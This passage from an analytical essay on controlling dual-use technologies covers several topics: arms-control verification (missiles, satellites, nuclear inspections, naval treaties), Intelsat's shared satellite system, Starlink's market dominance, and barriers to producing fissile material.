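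Distinguishability has four attributes. The first is physical. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some germs have both peaceful and military uses and are too small to see. The second is the development pathway, or whether the same equipment and processes produce both the military and civilian versions. The third is doctrine and deployment, since armed forces may keep or operate a technology in ways that no civilian would. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes years, other states have years to notice.

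Vaynman and Volpe describe integration by two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost, which they adapt from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. Pervasiveness is the range of tasks a technology performs. They call a technology with few uses niche, even if those uses are important. Marginal cost is the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit. A technology tends to spread if it is cheap or feeds into other inventions.

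Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to make sure it isn't secretly building them. The inspectors could also learn the weak points of other military drones that use the same parts, how fast the country might build more in a war, and which factories to bomb to stop it. They might even take home trade secrets about batteries. By contrast, inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about other technologies.

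Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of technology, and Vaynman and Volpe make a prediction for each.

| Kind of technology | Main obstacle | Prediction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Little from the technology itself | Best prospects, with many ways to monitor | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, satellites until 1970 |
| Indistinguishable and niche | Detecting cheating | Modest prospects: narrow limits with intrusive inspections | 6: nuclear technology, chemicals, hypersonic vehicles, biotechnology until 1953, rockets until 1970, firearms until 1840 |
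| Distinguishable and integrated | Protecting secrets | Modest prospects: no inspections, or tightly restricted ones | 16, including ships, aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles |
| Indistinguishable and integrated | Both | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953, satellites from 1970 |

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. There are 29 cases because rockets, satellites, biotechnology, firearms and drones each changed category once. Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had not missed any technology that states had limited. An appendix gives the coding rules and a history of each case, covering failed negotiations as well as treaties.

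### How missiles and satellites changed places

Rockets and satellites are the most informative cases, because a technology that changes category allows a comparison with itself.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a modified intercontinental missile, and early American space rockets also came from missile designs. In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The freeze would have required both to declare their rocket factories, announce their production plans and every launch, and let inspectors examine each rocket before launch, because a state could stockpile space rockets and later convert them into missiles. American spy satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so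 photographs could not distinguish the two programmes.

The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. It was also behind in missiles and expected to catch up, which gave it another reason to refuse a freeze. American officials worried too that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would reveal how American warheads got past defences, and there are signs that the United States would not have carried out its own proposal.

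Over the following years, the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Space launchers got bigger, kept using liquid fuel and stood for days on open pads at well-known sites. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armed forces moved to solid fuel and put them in hardened silos and later on mobile launchers. These changes were meant to protect the missiles, but they also made them easier to tell from space launchers. By the time of the SALT talks in the 1970s, the United States had stopped demanding inspections.

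Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that the rockets themselves had changed. They cite a 1971 intelligence estimate in which American analysts attributed their confidence to the physical differences between Soviet missiles and space launchers, and said little about better cameras. The early discovery of the Soviet launch sites supports this second view, although silos help with verification only if they can be photographed. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States by then. All three conditions changed between 1964 and 1972, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

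The difference between missiles and space rockets may not last. Iran tested a solid-fuelled rocket for launching satellites in 2022, and both Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers.

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Early ones did one job each, and their orbits and radio signals revealed what it was. Spy satellites, for example, usually flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. When the superpowers agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, they included no inspections, because American officials expected to spot any large violation themselves. The officials also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply. The ban's success therefore owed something to the weak incentive to cheat as well as to easy detection.

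During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors also came to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, however, treats the early 1980s as a series of Soviet proposals that Washington turned down. In the first talks, the Soviet Union wanted to count the planned American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to suggest how Moscow could verify that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspecting American space systems might expose sensitive information and harm their civilian uses.

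The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which is usually blamed for these failures because relations between the superpowers broke down after it. In June of that year the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles, and in the late 1980s they again agreed on missiles but not on satellites. This is strong evidence that something about satellites made the difference, though it might not have been verification alone. President Reagan had announced a plan for missile defences in space in 1983, and the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. A government that wants a weapon may use verification as a convenient objection, as opponents of the test ban did.

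Some newer equipment is just as ambiguous. In 2018 a British experiment tested a net and a small harpoon for catching space debris, either of which could in principle disable a satellite. For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and dozens of states have since made the same promise. Such a test leaves a cloud of debris that other countries can track, so they can detect violations without inspections. But they can respond only after the damage is done.

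### Why did states let nuclear inspectors in?

Civilian and military work are about as hard to tell apart in the nuclear industry as in any other. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and the plant that enriches it can keep going until the uranium is suitable for a bomb. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. American officials concluded that they could often locate nuclear plants through intelligence but rarely establish what went on inside them.

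States nevertheless accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants mostly make electricity or weapons material and are separate from other industry, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The treaty's limits were also narrow. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire any, but could still enrich uranium and extract plutonium as long as the IAEA verified that the purpose was peaceful.

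Inspectors can often check a nuclear plant without learning its most valuable secrets. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, described how they might monitor a plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. They would stay at the perimeter of the buildings and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched uranium and leftovers coming out. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 0.7 per cent uranium-235 goes in, and the product contains 4.2 per cent and the leftovers 0.2 per cent. The total weight and the weight of uranium-235 must each be the same going in and coming out, so the plant should produce 125 kg of product and 875 kg of leftovers. If it declares only 100 kg of product, the inspectors know that something is missing without having seen the centrifuges.

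This method can't find an undeclared plant. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA asked states to accept the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gave it stronger tools for finding hidden work. Even the protocol did not give inspectors a general right to inspect conventional military bases.

West Germany's worries about the treaty fit this explanation. In 1967 its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if it could see that the country wasn't building a bomb. To calm the fear of industrial espionage, President Lyndon Johnson offered to put America's peaceful nuclear plants under IAEA inspection.

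Other scholars emphasise that the superpowers pressed their allies to sign, or that the allies won concessions in return. These accounts are compatible with Vaynman and Volpe's, since pressure may explain why West Germany joined, and the isolation of nuclear plants may explain why it could let the inspectors in without too much risk.

Coe and Vaynman see the same logic in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets in a war.

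Isolation does less to protect the nuclear plants themselves. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, including some that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. A government that expects air strikes has reason to fear that inspection records could help the attackers, whether or not they did in this case. Vaynman and Volpe judged the security risks of nuclear inspections to be modest, but their data stop in 2020, so they could not take these strikes into account.

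### Naval limits without inspectors

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of the great powers' largest warships and the size of many smaller ones. Neither provided for inspections. Shipyards build many kinds of vessel, so inspectors would have seen a good deal of other work, but the parties thought inspections unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a ship slightly over the limit, but the Admiralty thought such small violations hardly mattered.

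Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory, since warships are both distinguishable and integrated. Distinguishability probably deserves only part of the credit, because battleships were enormous and slow to build, which would have made them easier to monitor even if merchant ships had never existed. The treaties restrained battleship building until the mid-1930s, but navies responded by competing in heavy cruisers built right up to the permitted size, and political changes in Japan and Germany eventually led both countries to abandon the limits.

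The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but failed to agree. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so verifying limits would have required inspectors. After the First World War the victors had sent inspectors into Germany, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. One firm produced artillery under cover of making railway equipment. Germany had to accept repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war. Britain was free to refuse inspections and did so because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that if inspectors revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing British promises to defend it.

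States that do need inspections can sometimes design them to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which travel on mobile launchers and can be hidden from satellites. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. In the second round of talks it suggested monitoring one production site with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all such land-based missiles and limited inspections to a set period.

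Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The missiles were the same as in the first round, but both governments now thought inspecting them was much less dangerous. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the technology, how negotiators design the inspections, and what leaders believe about the risks.

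### How strong is the evidence?

The broad pattern matches the predictions. States agreed to limits on both of the distinguishable, niche technologies, three of the six indistinguishable, niche ones and many of the sixteen distinguishable, integrated ones. They agreed to limits in only one of the five cases in the dead zone, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance. Distinguishability seems to matter more than integration, though the numbers are small and some agreements are more significant than others.

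Vaynman and Volpe did the coding for their own theory, and several of their decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. For example, they rate aircraft as highly distinguishable, but Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of limits on air forces between the world wars partly to the difficulty of telling military from civilian aviation. Chemical and biological weapons raise a bigger problem. Vaynman and Volpe describe both as niche weapons related to widespread civilian technologies, but classify chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as integrated. This puts the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, outside the dead zone. If chemical technology belonged inside it, the convention would be a clear counterexample.

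Scoring each dimension only as high or low makes such decisions more important, since a borderline technology must get one score or the other. Long-range missiles count as niche, for instance, although armies use shorter-range ones for many purposes. Finer scores would also show whether small differences in distinguishability have any effect, which the present data can't.

The predictions for the two middle groups are also hard to refute. Vaynman and Volpe predict what kind of difficulty negotiators will face, but only loosely whether they will overcome it. They count the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support because the two sides could not agree on inspections. They also count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as strong support, because its parties were able to agree on them. Both readings are fair, but the theory doesn't help much in forecasting whether negotiators will reach agreement,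 since it fits either outcome.

Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes when other things are equal, and they don't claim that it decides everything. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, considers other things far more important. He argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. But the Soviet Union also opposed much of what the United States wanted, and it still signed SALT and the INF Treaty. An article in War on the Rocks, an American journal of security policy, draws on a wider range of past agreements and finds that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

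States can also become unwilling to accept inspections, as happened with New START. They have also abandoned the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* notes. Both treaties included inspections that the parties had once accepted.

Vaynman and Volpe's data also leave out any technology that can't itself be a weapon or carry one. This excludes components such as computer chips, means of production such as high-performance computers, and support technologies such as communications and cryptology. It also excludes technologies that improve weapons, such as satellite navigation.

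They excluded these technologies for two reasons. First, their subject is arms control, in which states try to avoid the costs and dangers of competing in weapons, while governments may make rules about other technologies for different purposes, such as easier trade. Second, they wanted to avoid overstating the support for their theory. Most of the excluded technologies would score as indistinguishable and integrated, and states have made no arms control agreements to limit them, so including them would have filled the dead zone with cases that seemed to confirm the theory. But states had little reason to want limits on electricity or engines in the first place, so the absence of a treaty would prove nothing about verification.

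This was a sensible precaution, though one could say the same of motor vehicles, which remain in the data because soldiers can mount a gun on a pickup truck. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have made limits on motorised armies much easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the cost to the civilian economy would probably have been far too high.

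As a result, the data contain hardly any information technology. Cyber weapons are the main example, and a program for breaking into computers differs a good deal from the networks it attacks. So the failure to limit cyber weapons is poor evidence about whether states can govern the Internet, encryption or computer chips, especially where the aim is a shared standard that most states would gain from keeping.

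## Do economies of scale make international control easier?

More than a hundred countries ran a network of communications satellites together through Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, while the superpowers were failing to ban anti-satellite weapons. Intelsat is perhaps the clearest case of states jointly owning a commercially valuable technology. Satellites were then expensive to build and launch but cheap to share, which gave governments an obvious reason to own one system together, though the same costs also gave the leading country a reason to own it alone.

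### What does sharing save?

A satellite high above the equator can cover up to a third of the Earth. Once an operator has paid for that coverage, serving one more place costs almost nothing, as Frieden (1996) points out in *Privatization of Satellite Cooperatives*.

To illustrate the earlier formula for average cost, F/q + c, suppose that a global system costs $60 million a year regardless of how many telephone circuits it carries, and that each circuit adds $5,000. One large country needs 6,000 circuits, and four smaller countries need 1,000 each.

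| Who shares a system | Circuits | Average yearly cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 10,000 | $11,000 |
| The large country alone | 6,000 | $15,000 |
| The four smaller countries together | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| One smaller country alone | 1,000 | $65,000 |

One shared system costs $110 million a year, and five separate ones cost $350 million. Every country saves by sharing, but a smaller country cuts its bill by 83 per cent and the large country by only 27 per cent.

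Economies of scale also limit how many suppliers can survive. If customers will pay at most p per circuit, a system must sell F/(p − c) circuits to cover its costs. When p is $25,000, that is 3,000 circuits, so a market of 10,000 circuits can support at most three systems. With so few suppliers, only a few governments have to agree in order to control supply, as with the machines that make advanced chips.

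But on cost alone, the large country would rather own the system than share it at cost, while the smaller countries would rather share. The large country could build the system itself and charge the others $50,000 a circuit, which is still less than any of them would pay alone. It would take in $200 million, enough to cover the system's full $110 million cost and leave $90 million, whereas it would pay $66 million under sharing. The smaller countries could threaten to build a system together at $20,000 a circuit. Even if that forced the price down to $20,000, the large country would pay only $30 million for its own service, less than half of what it would pay under sharing.

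Growth further weakens the case for sharing. If everyone's traffic rose tenfold and one system could still carry it all, the four smaller countries would pay $6,500 a circuit by themselves and $5,600 in the shared system. Sharing would still save them $36 million a year, but that would be 14 per cent of their bill instead of 45 per cent, and they might well give it up to have a system of their own. The market would also have room for 33 systems instead of three.

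### How Intelsat began

The US Communications Satellite Act of 1962 made it American policy to set up a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). The act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private company, though the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Communications companies held half of its shares and the general public held the rest.

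The American government at first thought Comsat might make a separate deal with each country. Pelton, who worked for both Comsat and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the Europeans formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The Europeans had also considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The $20,000 circuit in the table was not yet an option.

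The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia reached interim agreements in August 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. They received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Comsat managed the system and bought the satellites from other firms by competitive tender.

Votes depended on how much each member expected to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which helped the United States. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent as other countries joined. Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, which would have reduced a 60.1 per cent share to 49.9 per cent. That is below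 the guaranteed minimum, so the initial share was probably nearer 61 per cent.

The United States could therefore block any proposal, but there were some it could not pass alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over the budget, contracts, launches or satellites, the additional share required fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then overrule a united Europe with the support of the other three. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

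Intelsat's members had an early dispute over a request from NASA, the American space agency. NASA needed communications with its ships in the Atlantic for crewed missions, and offered to pay for a slightly improved satellite if Intelsat would provide it quickly. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries could use. After a heated discussion, the members agreed to build NASA's satellite first. Pelton, whose boss chaired the meeting, remembers having to win over other members even though the United States had more than half the votes.

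Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, before Intelsat existed. Early Bird launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Satellites also needed less capital than investors had expected. Comsat raised its first $200 million with a plan for scores of satellites in low orbit, but three in high orbit were enough to cover most of the world. This made the shared system cheaper, and would eventually make competing systems cheaper too.

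### Why the arrangement came apart

The interim agreements could favour the United States because everyone had promised to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969 and produced definitive agreements that took effect in February 1973. These capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, no matter how much the country used the system. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. Comsat had to give up its role as manager by February 1979. Whalen, in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*, thinks it was already clear in 1964 that Comsat would not control the future of satellite communications.

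Intelsat's yearly charge for a voice circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s, even though general prices had more than doubled. Scale explains only part of the drop, because engineers were also making satellites more powerful and finding ways to fit more calls into the same radio frequencies.

Much of the saving never reached callers. Intelsat's owners were mostly national telephone monopolies, and Pelton says they kept international rates high and used the difference to subsidise other services. Bank of America and other banks with large telephone bills pressed for competition. In the 1980s the American company PanAmSat and four other new firms applied to launch their own satellites, and the Reagan administration proposed letting them carry business traffic while Intelsat kept the public telephone service.

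Intelsat was easy to undercut because it had to charge the same rate for each type of service on every route. Customers on busy routes therefore paid more than it cost to serve them, and customers on quiet routes paid less. A newcomer could choose to serve only the profitable customers. According to Frieden, one newcomer, PanAmSat, earned 72 per cent of its $116 million revenue in 1995 from broadcasting and about 2 per cent from basic telephone service. When Intelsat cut its prices to compete in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors.

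Regional systems also took customers from Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over calls between fixed points in the 1990s. By 2000, Intelsat owned only nineteen of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites working in high orbit. That year Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise. It became a private company in 2001, and investors bought it for $5 billion in 2005.

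Frieden warned in 1996 that privatisation might leave poorer countries with a worse telephone service, because private firms showed little interest in serving them. To guard against this, the member states kept a small treaty organisation, which had no satellites, to hold the new company to its obligations. In 2005 the company still served every country, and Katkin judged the risk of losing that coverage remote.

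Private owners then reconsolidated much of the industry. Intelsat bought PanAmSat in 2006, taking on debts that later led to bankruptcy, and SES, a rival based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat on 17 July 2025. The combined company has about 120 satellites. Large operators evidently still had advantages over small ones after governments stopped running the system.

### Was it scale or the Cold War?

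The cost calculation suggests that a country as far ahead as the United States should have built the system itself and sold the service. It could have done so, since it had the rockets and the technology, and investors wanted more Comsat shares than the company had to sell. But Forethought finds that the American government committed to sharing without much pressure from abroad, and before it had a serious plan for how to do it.

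The United States had largely political reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a quick success. It also hoped to win influence in developing countries by reaching them first. Officials expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise create a private monopoly serving only developed countries.

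Telephone calls also need equipment at both ends, so each new user makes the service more valuable to the existing ones. This network effect differs from an economy of scale, which makes the service cheaper to provide. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, so a global system required some foreign consent. A leader can exploit economies of scale by charging high prices to countries that have no alternative, but network effects give it more reason to bring those countries in on terms they will accept.

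The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. Joining Intelsat would have been cheaper, but votes were based on international telephone traffic, and Soviet citizens made so few calls abroad that their government would have had very little influence. Armed forces also set up their own satellite systems. The savings from sharing a network were not enough to attract a rival state, or to persuade armed forces to rely on a system that foreigners helped to run.

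The Cold War better explains why the United States offered to share a satellite system than why the Intelsat arrangement broke down. American support for Intelsat did weaken after 1989, as we would expect if the Cold War had sustained it, but the Reagan administration had already backed private competitors during the Cold War. By then, traffic had grown and satellites could do more for the money, which are the conditions under which the calculation predicts that separate systems become affordable.

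### Sharing as a form of dominance

A sceptic could say that the United States did not really give up control in 1964. It had a majority of the votes, an American company managed the system, and American manufacturers built the main satellites. The rule against regional systems protected this position, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. The other members accepted these terms because they had no better alternative. Their share of the votes grew when the agreements came up for renewal, when European industry was stronger. This case somewhat qualifies Rabitz's point that unequal capacity makes robust agreements harder, since inequality seems to have made a quick agreement easier, though on the leader's terms.

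The United States also used its lead in rockets to protect the shared system, Intelsat. In the early 1970s France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie and asked the Americans to launch it. The United States agreed only on the condition that Symphonie not compete commercially with Intelsat. The satellite went up in 1974, but the restriction helped persuade European governments to fund an expensive rocket of their own, Ariane, rather than rely on buying launches. Ariane first flew in 1979. A dominant supplier can enforce rules on its customers for a while, but each time it does, it gives them another reason to duplicate the technology.

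A leader's dominance helps less with an agreement to restrain a technology than with an agreement to build one. If being ahead makes it cheaper to get further ahead, the leader loses more from a pause than anyone else does, and the followers may suspect that any limit will preserve the gap. Intelsat did not face this problem because its members were agreeing to build a satellite system.

### Does it matter whether states or firms are in charge?

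Drezner thinks it matters how far governments drive an innovation. He also argues that any technological change redistributes wealth and disrupts society. It creates winners and losers, changes what they want, and gives them a chance to build new norms and organisations.

Communications satellites depended more on governments in the 1960s than in the 1980s, though private firms were involved from the start. AT&T built the experimental Telstar satellite, and Hughes Aircraft began designing a high-orbit satellite with its own money before NASA paid it about $4 million for three. But NASA was an important early customer, Congress decided who would represent the United States, and in many other countries the telephone company was part of the state. These governments and monopolies benefited early, and they built Intelsat. By the 1980s, some private firms could profit from launching satellites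 if the rules allowed it, and they lobbied to change the rules.

Drezner's argument helps explain why similar economies of scale can lead to different kinds of governance. A government that pays for a technology can trade a share of it for votes, prestige or an alliance, which are of little use to a firm that has to answer to its shareholders. Governments can still regulate the firm, but they then have to negotiate with an owner that already has customers, lawyers and its own plans.

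### Two-thirds of the satellites

The 1961 fear that one American company would own the world's satellite network has come fairly close to being realised. Fewer than 2,000 satellites were active at the start of 2019 (Space Daily, *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth*, 2026). By 17 September 2026 there were 16,810, and 11,114 of them, or 66 per cent, belonged to Starlink, the Internet service of the American rocket company SpaceX (McDowell, *Satellite statistics*, 2026). Starlink satellites are fairly small, so their share by weight is lower, at 54 per cent. SpaceX has launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined (Wall, *Launch monster*, 2026).

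Cheaper launches made this possible. Before SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, launches to low orbit averaged about $18,500 per kilogram across the industry, according to the newsletter Charting the Rubicon, which draws on SpaceX's filing with the American financial regulator. The figure is $2,700 for Falcon 9 and $1,400 for the larger Falcon Heavy. SpaceX is aiming for about $185 with its new rocket, Starship. New Space Economy cautions that this would be the company's own cost, not necessarily the price to customers, and that SpaceX won't have proved it until Starship is fully reusable and flies often.

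Starlink's active satellites weigh about 6,140 tonnes. Launching them would cost roughly $114 billion at the old average and $17 billion at the Falcon 9 figure. The lower sum comes to about $1,600 for each of the 10.3 million subscribers Starlink had in March 2026. A competitor with a similar network and one million subscribers would have to recover about $16,600 from each. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of building and replacing the satellites, but it shows how hard it would be for a small operator to match Starlink's prices.

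Starlink's revenue per subscriber fell from $99 a month in 2023 to $66 in early 2026. The company attributes the latest year's fall mainly to expansion abroad and cheaper plans, so the decline is weak evidence that economies of scale have lowered its costs and that customers are receiving the savings. Under Intelsat, such savings often failed to reach customers.

Economies of scale in launching reinforce economies of scale in satellites. SpaceX carried 2,213 tonnes into orbit on 170 launches in 2025, more than 80 per cent of the world total. In *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, Canales (2026) argues that launch capacity is now scarcer than money or radio spectrum in the satellite business, and that every operator's schedule depends on Starship. Many of Starlink's competitors therefore depend on its owner, SpaceX, for launches, much as France and West Germany depended on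 the United States in the 1970s.

### Would states find it easier to agree about one firm?

A single dominant firm simplifies regulation for the government that has authority over it. SpaceX needs American licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. It also needs permission from the regulator in each country where it sells Starlink, which served 164 countries, territories and other markets in early 2026. A government can refuse, much as governments in the 1960s could refuse a ground station. But Starlink terminals are small enough to smuggle, and people in Iran have used the service without their government's consent.

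SpaceX also reaches many more countries than officials expected an AT&T monopoly to reach, so private ownership need not limit the service to rich countries. But other governments have no say in how the network operates. In Intelsat, even the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes for important decisions. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), Elon Musk alone held 84.3 per cent of the company's votes shortly before it offered shares to the public, and expected to keep nearly all of them afterwards. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and other governments had no vote on the decision.

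The American government has less reason to offer other states a share than it had in 1964. SpaceX is its main launch provider and runs a separate secure satellite network for it, so the government already gets much of the benefit of the company's scale. It also has no plan like the old one to impress developing countries with a shared system. And because it doesn't own SpaceX, it couldn't give other states votes in the company without buying shares or changing the law.

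Other governments are again paying for duplicate satellite networks. The European Union has commissioned IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites, with SES among the contractors, and China is launching networks meant to include thousands. If these networks succeed, more governments will have to agree before any rule covers most of the world's satellites, but each will have something to offer in return, as the Europeans did by the time they renegotiated Intelsat.

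For now, whether states can agree depends heavily on the United States. SpaceX operates two-thirds of active satellites, and the United States could immediately cover them all by writing an international rule on avoiding collisions into the company's licences. Without the United States, an agreement among all the other countries would cover at most the remaining third.

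## How long do high barriers to entry keep a technology under control?

Controlling the supply of a technology works only while the states shut out can't make it themselves, so how long the control lasts depends on what those states lack and how quickly they can acquire it. European governments took less than ten years to get their own rocket after the United States put conditions on launching the Symphonie satellites.

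Would-be developers of a technology may lack money, material, equipment or tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Export licensing can stop a shipment of material or equipment, but it does little to limit access to money, and tacit knowledge mostly travels with the people who have it.

For money, the delay is easy to estimate. Suppose that entry costs B times as much as a state can now spend, that the cost falls at a rate of r a year and that the state's budget grows at a rate of g. With continuous compounding, the state can afford to enter after

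(ln B)/(r + g)

years. If B is 100, g is 4 per cent and the cost never falls, the state will wait 115 years. If the cost halves every two and a half years, it will wait between 14 and 15.

An entrant also needs the material, the equipment and the skill, so it can't succeed until the last of these barriers falls. The barriers partly depend on each other, because an entrant with money can hire skilled people, and a better machine can make some of their skill unnecessary.

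### Why bomb material is hard to get

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that weapon designers usually want uranium with more than 90 per cent uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238, the more common isotope, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then has to separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive.

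Making this material took most of the effort in the first bomb project. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its roughly $1.9 billion on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years but had no way to make the material for it.

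The United States saw early on that this barrier might not last. In 1960 the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to get Western European allies to put secrecy and export controls on their research into gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, quotes a State Department adviser who feared that countries could use unclassified centrifuge research to enrich uranium in secret. According to another of the archive's accounts, American experts thought that West Germany had the most advanced programme and that secrecy could protect only the latest improvements, so they also recommended safeguards on exports.

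The modern supplier groups apply the same idea more widely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires exporters of specialised nuclear equipment to make sure that IAEA safeguards cover what they sell. In 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a list of the items this covers. Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement for inspections. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has grown to 48 members. Its members agree to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, they extended their controls to industrial goods with nuclear uses, such as some machine tools.

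A small number of sellers makes this kind of control practical. In 2016 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants and fewer than ten that supplied the technology or nuclear reactors. The number of countries with plants has hardly changed since. SIPRI's tables for 2025 list 14 states with significant enrichment plants, and Israel, which has a reprocessing plant, brings the total to 15. Only 12 of the 15 have a plant that SIPRI lists as operational. Japan's enrichment plant is idle, there is no evidence that Argentina's has produced anything since it reopened, and the condition of Iran's is uncertain after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 and early 2026.

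Economies of scale help keep uranium enrichment under control, because most countries with a few reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than they can make it. They therefore have little commercial reason to build an enrichment plant, and if one does, other countries are likely to ask why. The commercial plant at Gronau in Germany has between 225 and 450 times the capacity of North Korea's known plant at Yongbyon. A plant the size of Yongbyon's could hardly compete in the market for reactor fuel, but it is large enough to supply a weapons programme.

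### Kennedy's forecast

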